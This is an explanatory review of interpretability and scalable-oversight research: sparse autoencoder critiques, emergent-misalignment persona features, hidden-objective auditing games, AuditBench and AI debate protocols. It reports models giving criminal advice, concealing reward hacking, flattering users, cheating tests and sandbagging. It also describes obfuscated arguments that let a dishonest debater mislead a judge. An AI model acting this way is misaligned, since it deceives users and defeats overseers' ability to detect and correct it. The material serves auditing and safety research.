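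*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes instead. It defines canonical units as a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. The researchers added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones and checked whether reconstruction improved. In one comparison on GPT-2, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, including one for "make sure", had no close match in an SAE half the size. Adding such latents generally improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which is direct evidence that it was incomplete.

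To test whether latents can be broken down, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents, which described each latent as a sum of about four parts. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

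This second result is weaker evidence. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so they missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A model might also represent Einstein as a single concept even if its direction is close to those of related concepts. And the test relied on automated descriptions, whose scores Heap and colleagues had questioned.

Both papers end by narrowing the claim. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Neel Nanda and other SAE developers co-wrote the second paper. The narrower claim is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the plan to list and check every feature. A safety team that follows that plan with one SAE cannot tell whether a dangerous feature is absent from the model or only from that SAE.

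### Known features and frozen weights

Researchers can test SAEs against known features by building artificial activations from features they choose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

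| Design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the second condition, which is closer to real data, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. The February 2026 version of the paper reported a recovery rate of 9% for SAEs in general. The revised abstract gives 7–9% for three of the four designs, which is fairer to TopK.

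In their other experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. Fabien Roger had used random probes in a similar way to test contrast-consistent search. One version had fixed random directions for its latents. Another had a fixed random encoder, so which texts made each latent fire was largely random. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, training could adjust the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

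The table gives results for the BatchTopK design. The probing test uses the single best latent to detect a concept, and guessing scores 0.50. In the editing test, researchers change latents to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
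| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained version scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. With the random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The paper's abstract says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong. That claim relies on the best of the three baselines on each measure, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. In repeated runs on two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But the gaps are small given how much randomness is built into the baselines. At a later layer of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 on editing and every frozen version scored at least 0.491, so the test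 hardly distinguishes trained SAEs from frozen ones.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That leaves a lot of room for learning, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that such a latent has almost no chance of matching a true feature closely, but it can match one partly. Room for learning doesn't fully explain the scores, though. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of up to about 0.31, probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

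### Was the artificial data a fair test?

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledged that their artificial features occur independently, whereas real ones are correlated. They argued that realistic data would only be harder. That is uncertain because their artificial data were unusually crowded, with 20 active features per 100 dimensions, compared with 3 to 14 active latents per 100 dimensions in their experiments on Gemma. Directions in a small space also overlap more. However, TopK's near-perfect result in the first condition shows that the task was possible.

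The researchers then tried SynthSAEBench, a newer artificial dataset with more structured correlations. TopK again did best. Its latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 or 0.83 with the nearest true features, depending on the sparsity setting, while the other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50. So the gap between reconstruction and recovery appeared on both datasets.

On real activations, partly random TopK SAEs stayed competitive with trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simplified setup. But if the setup is too simple for a success to carry over to real models, then to be consistent they should also treat the other designs' failures on it as weaker evidence about real models.

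### Newer designs

Some defenders accept the faults and point to designs that repair them. In feature absorption, for example, an SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion", and the general latent then fails to fire on "lion". Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. This makes the smallest dictionary more likely to keep general concepts. Bussmann and Nanda, who had helped to show that latents are not canonical units, were among the inventors.

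Smith and colleagues, though pessimistic about SAEs, praised Matryoshka SAEs for substantial progress on absorption and on the tendency to merge several concepts into one latent. The design showed no such progress in recovering artificial features. In a test with independent features, Matryoshka SAEs found a few more of the moderately common features than similar designs did but missed some of the most common ones. This test was unlikely to reveal the design's strength, because independent features include no general concepts with special cases. Matryoshka SAEs also had the lowest average match on SynthSAEBench.

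Transcoders are trained on a different task from SAEs. An SAE reconstructs one set of activations, while a transcoder predicts the output of part of the network from its input, so its latents should reveal more about the computation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues for them. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders or claim that their results apply to them. But random networks can also get high interpretability scores, so a higher score for transcoders would also need to be compared with scores for random versions. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders would transform the field any more than SAEs had.

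### Had the defenders relied on the same scores?

Many proponents of SAEs had used automated interpretability scores themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the papers that made SAEs popular in 2023, used them. Karvonen was the first author of SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which includes this score, and Marks and Nanda were coauthors. When EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, introduced its own scoring software, it said that SAEs "recover a diversity of interpretable, monosemantic features". Some critics had also promoted SAEs. In 2025 Korznikov's group proposed its own SAE design and described it in the paper's title as uncovering "atomic features".

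Anyone who blames the interpretability score for the negative result should also put less trust in earlier successes measured by it. Some defenders accepted this, including the DeepMind team, which pointed out the weakness in its own past method. SAEBench had never depended on interpretability alone. There is less reason to doubt earlier results where researchers had already compared trained networks with random ones, as Bricken and colleagues had.

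Similar doubts now apply to the other scores in SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked whether they give stable results when repeated on the same SAE, match the ground truth on artificial data, and distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two of them, including one for removing misleading correlations, failed more than one check, and Chanin advises against using them at all. The others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new scoring framework.

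Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes an SAE design should also train the three partly random versions and report the gap on every existing measure, ideally over several runs. They call their findings a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and accept that a design that clearly beat its random versions would be stronger evidence of real features.

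## A new use for sparse autoencoders: suggesting hypotheses

By early 2025, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had performed worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts and steering models. Some of their supporters replied that researchers had used SAEs for the wrong tasks. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend SAEs for finding concepts nobody has thought of yet, and other methods for concepts researchers can already name.

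### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues sort the published studies by whether the researcher chose a concept in advance. Someone who fits a probe for basketball players, or steers a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, already has a concept in mind, while someone who asks what makes readers click on a headline wants a list of candidates.

| Task | Does the researcher name the concept first? | Result for SAEs |
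|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept in a text | Yes | No better than simple probes, or worse |
| Steering a model towards a concept | Yes | Worse than prompting and fine-tuning |
| Removing a model's knowledge of a subject | Yes | Negative |
| Finding what in a text predicts an outcome | No | Better than three other methods |
| Finding which concepts a model uses for a task | No | New findings, without a contest against a simpler method |

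The first two rows cover AxBench and the work of Kantamneni and colleagues. The last row refers to a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a close relative of SAEs. In one of their examples, a model writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model starts the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" are active, which suggests the model plans its rhyme.

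Peng and colleagues also say the difference should matter because there are many good ways to act on a known concept, but few ways to produce a manageable list of precise candidates. Errors also do less harm in the second task. Suppose a latent for headlines that mention surprise misses half of them. A monitor that relies on this latent will fail, but a researcher who only wants the idea can have a language model mark every headline that mentions surprise and check whether those headlines get more clicks, without using the latent again.

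### Did the distinction come before the failures?

Peng and colleagues cite the negative results and Google DeepMind's decision to move away from SAEs, so they drew their distinction between known and unknown concepts after seeing the studies of both. The same five people had also written the main positive study, on predicting outcomes. It is easy to find a distinction that fits a handful of results in hindsight. A distinction between strong and weak baselines would fit these almost as well, because researchers had tested SAEs against strong baselines on the known concepts and against weaker ones or none on the unknown concepts.

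The new use predates the distinction. The five researchers submitted *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025) on 5 February 2025, within weeks of AxBench and before the DeepMind report. In that report, Smith and colleagues already counted hypothesis generation and model auditing among the few "signs of life" for SAEs. Neel Nanda, a coauthor, told Marks in their exchange about the report that most of the good applications were in hypothesis generation and discovery. He leaned towards making this the field's main focus but saw good arguments against it.

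Discovery was one of the original hopes for SAEs, along with monitoring and control. The supporters therefore kept an old aim and gave up others, which is fairer than inventing a new aim after a failure. Their distinction between known and unknown concepts also implies that SAEs should keep doing well at finding unknown concepts when the baselines get stronger. This prediction is loose, and a later version of the paper adds that SAEs may still be useful for known concepts too. But by 2026 several groups had run experiments relevant to the prediction.

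### Headlines, speeches and restaurant reviews

The best evidence for the new use comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, by Movva, Peng and colleagues. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts from texts paired with outcomes, such as headlines and the clicks they received.

1. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its meaning, and train a small SAE on these lists.
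2. Pick the latents that best predict the outcome, using a regression that gives most latents a weight of zero.
3. Show GPT-4o some texts on which a chosen latent fires strongly and some on which it fires weakly, and ask what sets the first group apart. The answer, for instance "mentions being surprised or shocked", is the hypothesis.

The third step replaces a latent with a description, which could lose the latent's power to predict. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with a property and texts without it. Then

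|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m measures how well the description fits. It is how often the latent fires when the described concept is present or how often the concept is present when the latent fires, whichever is smaller. Similarly, q is the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the latent is off, whichever is smaller. Suppose the outcome differs by 0.25 depending on whether the latent fires, with m = 0.9 and q = 0.95. The limit is then about 0.105, so the described concept must make a difference of at least 0.145. If m is only 0.7, the limit rises to about 0.32, which is more than 0.25, so the concept may make no difference at all. Movva and colleagues therefore also tested the hypotheses on texts they had held back.

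They used three datasets: pairs of headlines for the same article, speeches in the US Congress labelled by party, and restaurant reviews with star ratings. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many of each method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant when tested together with the others for the same dataset. The times and costs are for the speeches only.

| Method | Significant hypotheses | Time | Cost |
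|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| NLParam, a neural network whose neurons a language model describes | 24 | 905 minutes | $69.92 |
| BERTopic, which clusters texts by topic | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model with examples | 20 | 575 minutes | $11.02 |

Some of the findings were new, although other researchers had studied the data closely. All 15 significant hypotheses about headlines remained significant after Movva and colleagues controlled for five that an earlier study had found with a language model. One of the 15 was that headlines get fewer clicks when they are about actions that help a community.

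The language-model baseline, HypoGeniC, could have been stronger. It used GPT-4o-mini, its default, to generate hypotheses, while the other methods used the larger GPT-4o. Even so, its hypotheses predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than the SAE's. Movva and colleagues object that HypoGeniC's best hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, nearly restate the rating.

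For AI safety, a more important limitation is that these SAEs were trained on embeddings of headlines, speeches and reviews. The result describes patterns in a dataset, as *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also points out, rather than how another model behaves. The method can still help when the dataset comes from AI development. Peng and colleagues mention a later study in which SAEs showed that human judgements used to train chatbots often favoured toxic responses. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the approach to find signs of AI-written text.

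### Finding flaws in datasets

SAEs can also reveal faults in researchers' data. Kantamneni and colleagues found two such cases, though SAEs had performed poorly in their probing experiments.

The first was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the label did look ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. In an earlier check by native speakers, the figure was 13%, so some of the 25% may be the models' mistakes.

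The second dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. The latent that best distinguished them fired mainly on punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. A detector trained on these data could score well without learning anything about how AI writes.

An ordinary probe also revealed both flaws. On CoLA, it flagged much the same kind of mislabelled sentence. On the second dataset, the researchers ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. SAEs are therefore not necessary for this kind of work. But the researchers found both flaws with an SAE first and tried the probe once they knew what to look for, so these results don't show that anyone would have noticed the flaws using a probe alone.

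Kantamneni and colleagues name two remaining advantages of SAEs. Researchers can look up existing descriptions of the latents online, and an SAE splits a difference between two groups of texts into several features, whereas a probe gives only one combined direction. The single latent and the ordinary probe were about equally accurate overall, but the latent classified much better on the CoLA sentences that the three models flagged as mislabelled.

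### The characters behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, a safety problem that had puzzled researchers. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated areas too. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

To find the cause, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the model before and after fine-tuning.

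1. They ran both versions on prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their activity had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of about 1,000 latents near the top of the ranking.
3. They kept the ten that most strongly made it misbehave, and checked that subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.
4. They read the texts on which these ten fire.

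The strongest latent activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI named it the "toxic persona". Several others relate to sarcasm. The researchers concluded that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. The model then takes on their other behaviour too.

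The finding has held up on other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features in four openly available models for sarcasm, deception and characters used in jailbreaks. Steering with single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal.

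This is a discovery in the sense of Peng and colleagues, because the OpenAI researchers did not specify villains as a concept for the SAE to find. But they already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it, and compared two versions of a model separated by a short round of training. They acknowledged that this made their audit relatively easy. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the revealing prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, but an auditor would have had to recognise them as important. The researchers wrote that SAEs had let them make progress faster than simpler methods, but they based this on their experience rather than a measured comparison.

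Their most practical result was that the toxic persona latent gave early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the latent was already clearly more active, while the standard test for misalignment still showed none. Misbehaviour appeared on that test at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

Peng and colleagues distinguished between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones, and an alarm of this kind does the second. Once researchers have found the toxic persona, it is a known concept, and ordinary probes have usually been better than SAEs at detecting those. So even if the SAE was the best way to find the persona, a probe may be a better way to monitor for it.

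### Looking for hidden objectives

In a real audit, nobody knows in advance what, if anything, is wrong with the model. To imitate this, Anthropic held a game in 2025 in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded, and then to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

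SAEs at first seemed the best tool in this game, but Marks, who had led the work, later reported that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. He concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had thought. Access to the data mattered a great deal for solving the game. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread presents it as a new result that AI agents can solve the game without the training data, using natural-language autoencoders, a newer tool that describes activations in sentences.

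A single game with four teams can't show how much each tool contributed, so Anthropic used AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Anthropic has also used its auditing agents to help check its leading models, such as Claude 4.

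AuditBench tests the tools separately. Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, trained 56 versions of a Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour after each investigation. The table gives the share of investigations in which one of the guesses was right.

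| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| The same, with the target writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The same, with the first words of the target's answer supplied | 51.6% |

These three methods need no access to a model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the scepticism once in 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 times with an SAE, which had pointed to features about AI governance. But it succeeded 15 times with two of the methods in the table.

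This result counts against the prediction, because the agent was looking for something unknown. However, the agent was partly responsible for the failure. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passes only the given test cases. The SAE brought up a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have followed up on this clue. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that fine-tuned behaviours may be easier to detect than those that develop more gradually. They mention another game, about models that deliberately do badly on tests, in which investigators failed without access to the models' internals.

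### SAEs against a model that simply reads

Language models can also read text to look for anything unexpected. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Nanda co-wrote, reports that SAEs found larger differences between the responses of two chatbots than two methods based on language models did, and at lower cost.

Two months later he and Arthur Conmy, another author of the DeepMind report, were on the team that published a less favourable one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model method and also changed how they scored a hypothesis. Earlier work had measured how much more often a behaviour occurs in one model than in the other. Suppose a behaviour distinguishes two responses in a share f of cases, and the hypothesis names the right model in a share a of those. The difference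 is then

f · a − f · (1 − a) = f · (2a − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of cases (f = 0.1) and is always right (a = 1) scores 0.1. A hypothesis that applies to every case but is right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, gets the same score. Kempf and colleagues therefore reported f and a separately. They also had language models rate how interesting and how general each hypothesis was.

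The SAE and the language model did about equally well on frequency, accuracy and interest, but the language model's hypotheses were more general. When the two methods compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's hypothesis was that one version used tables to organise information, while the SAE method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to type such tables. In a test with a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method was better at picking out details such as mathematical notation.

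Neither method found the hidden behaviour of a third model, which researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption hardly ever showed in the responses, and both methods examined only the responses. The SAE was attached to a separate model that read them. An SAE on the third model's own activations might have found the assumption, and access to activations should give SAEs an advantage over a model that only reads the responses. But there is no general sign of that advantage yet. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools that read a model's activations and asked them to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the model's behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

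### What remains of the inventory?

These comparisons support the view that SAEs are one tool among several for sorting data into groups. Marks accepted this description and wrote that he had always treated SAEs as "fancy clustering" with a loose connection to what happens inside the model. The OpenAI team used that connection to test whether its latents caused the misbehaviour, which it could not have done with clusters of texts. The comparison with BERTopic also suggests that SAEs can be much better than ordinary clustering.

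Their defenders answer that safety work needs tools that find the unexpected, because ordinary evaluations detect only what their designers thought to test. Kempf and colleagues start from the same premise, although their results favour the language model at least as much as the SAE. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* argues that language models are hard to use on very large datasets, and that an SAE's dictionary supplies many hypotheses. The low cost of HypotheSAEs supports this argument.

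Marks estimated that discovery accounts for about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He considered the problem that SHIFT is meant to solve more important. In that problem, the concept is known but no available data isolate it. It has no obvious place in the scheme of Peng and colleagues.

Unlike the original plan to list and check every feature, generating hypotheses doesn't require a complete list. The SAEs in HypotheSAEs had only about a thousand latents, which was enough for one dataset. Researchers can test each suggested hypothesis and discard the bad ones, but this doesn't reveal the hypotheses that the SAE missed. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own scores, which don't count the differences that a method misses.

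## Human debates on physics questions, and the redesigned rules that followed

Contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders both read a model's activations. Debate tries to make honesty the winning strategy in a game, without looking at activations. Its inventors asked for tests with human debaters and judges, then helped run some. The results led them to rewrite the rules several times and give up part of the original claim.

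### The game and its central bet

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A judge picks the system that gave the most useful true information, and developers train both systems to win.

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters consider decisive, not every consideration about both places. Irving and colleagues hypothesize that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an honest debater needs to expose only one flaw.

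A mathematical example shows how much such a game could achieve. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too. Bob says which count is false, Alice splits that half again, and after twenty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

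In the proof, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy. They had also played an informal version in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found it "extremely difficult to lie".

### Physics questions and dishonest tactics

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a more demanding test that they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with Irving on the team. One human debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics question, and another defended a wrong one. The 2018 proposal had recommended this design because if the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy.

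The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The questions need little mathematics but easily confuse people without training. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

The early debates did not work reliably. The researchers first suspected the judges, since online workers tend to rush. But the debates still failed with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The researchers later required online judges to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly. The judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would be hard for them.

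The researchers dropped a planned statistical comparison with judges who had seen no debate, because informal trials were quicker. Their evidence is therefore mainly a list of tactics that worked for dishonest debaters, not a measured error rate. That list is still enough to show that, under the early rules, honesty lacked the systematic advantage they were looking for.

Some dishonest debaters avoided giving definite answers. When an honest debater asked what would happen if an iceberg's density varied, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano list this problem and later ones, along with the rules meant to fix them.

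| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and changing the subject | Debaters list their claims, and the next round is about a single disputed one |
| True claims that mislead when combined | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Using a phrase in two senses | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same question endlessly | Choosing the next topic costs part of a debater's score |
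| Claiming 99.99% certainty when 98% is right | Scores depend on the accuracy of stated probabilities |

Cross-examination was meant to address arguments like one dishonest debater's claim that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub need not overflow, because the air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air together, the total displacement does not increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the current objection.

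Under the new rule, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made an earlier statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't adjust its answer. Only an AI system can be copied this way, so the researchers had human debaters go back and replay the debate after an unexpected answer, or brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

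These changes amount to promising a better variant, which was fair here because the team had described its procedure in advance: run debates, identify what went wrong, change the rules and try again. It had also said what would count as a negative result, such as a clear problem that makes debate impossible for some kinds of question. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that none of their rules could fix.

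### An error that neither side can find

The researchers called this problem the obfuscated argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and one is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. If the honest debater challenges one step, the challenge succeeds 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step and a failed objection, even though the argument does not support its conclusion.

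Checking more steps helps only slowly. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that either all 100 steps are right or exactly one is wrong, and that both are equally likely.

| Steps checked and found correct | Chance that the flawed argument gets this far | Judge's belief that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 10% | 90.9% |

The judge can't solve this by siding with whoever doubts a long argument. An honest debater will say that a flawed argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound one.

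A liar can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, the second assertion is true whenever A is false, so exactly one of the two is false. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Splitting both assertions the same way gives four, one of which is false. After seven rounds there are 128, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

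Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments looked similar. They had written out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and learned that the team had not tested this systematically. The reader also suggested debating whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. This is difficult because a physicist who has solved many similar problems may sense that an approach is needlessly messy but be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson.

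The method's own proponents published the flaw. Christiano had co-written the 2018 proposal, and Irving, its first author, commented on drafts of the 2020 report. Irving and others had raised the theoretical worry years earlier, and the 2020 report showed that people could exploit the weakness in ordinary language.

Barnes and Christiano responded by narrowing their claim. They had hoped that debate could verify anything supported by an argument whose steps people understand, even if the argument was impossibly long. They now called this hope "overly optimistic". In complexity terms, they moved from PSPACE to MA, a class of problems for which a debater can write out a complete proof and a judge can check it. They said that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that overturning it would take many flaws. Each condition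 later became the basis of a new protocol.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) covers arguments that a debater can write out in full. One AI system writes down every step in a form that a person could judge. Its opponent, which has learned to predict such judgements, looks for a wrong step, and a person checks only the disputed part. In the 100-step example, the opponent can examine every step and no longer has to guess.

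"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proved that the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. One of the main theorems was formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The method's weakness is that someone has to produce the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a model may reach an answer in a few steps of its own, even when a version people can judge would be far too long to write. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, which brings back the original problem.

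### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

The second protocol, prover-estimator debate, allows for the possibility that nobody can find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two AI systems different roles.

1. The prover states an answer and splits it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
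3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the last round the prover's reward is

a · (o − p)

where p is the estimator's probability and o is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover sets a to 1 if it thinks p is too low, to −1 if it thinks p is too high, and to 0 if it thinks p is about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

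In the argument with 100 steps and one hidden error, the estimator might give every step a 0.99 probability of being correct. The prover can't locate the error either. If it picks a step and claims that the probability is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in the other 1%. Its average reward is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so it no longer gains from the hidden error.

In earlier rounds, the prover earns rewards by predicting how the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims conflict with its probability for the claim they support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the estimator can keep a lying prover's gains small on average, using computation comparable to the prover's. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a real debate would have to split an argument into a few parts at a time.

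### What the stability assumption excludes

The difficulty arises when the prover is honest. Suppose all 100 steps are right, but a dishonest estimator says the conclusion is false and still gives every step a 0.99 probability of being right. These claims are consistent, since they describe an argument with one hidden error. The honest prover can gain only 0.01 by pointing to a step.

To ensure honest provers win, the protocol requires arguments that do not depend on such small differences. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. A low ρ means a robust argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a claim that is true if most published papers support it. The table uses 99 papers throughout and adds the chain of 100 steps.

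| Basis of the claim | Fewest errors that would overturn it | ρ | Chance that one random check finds an error, if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all necessary | 1 | 100 | at least 1% |
| 50 of 99 papers | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 66 of 99 papers | 17 | about 3.9 | at least 26% |

Ten random checks would expose a false claim in the last row about 95% of the time, but would expose a flawed chain of 100 steps only 10% of the time. For that chain, the new protocol saves no work over checking every step. The protocol also rejects a true answer if the prover has only delicate arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true delicate arguments from false ones.

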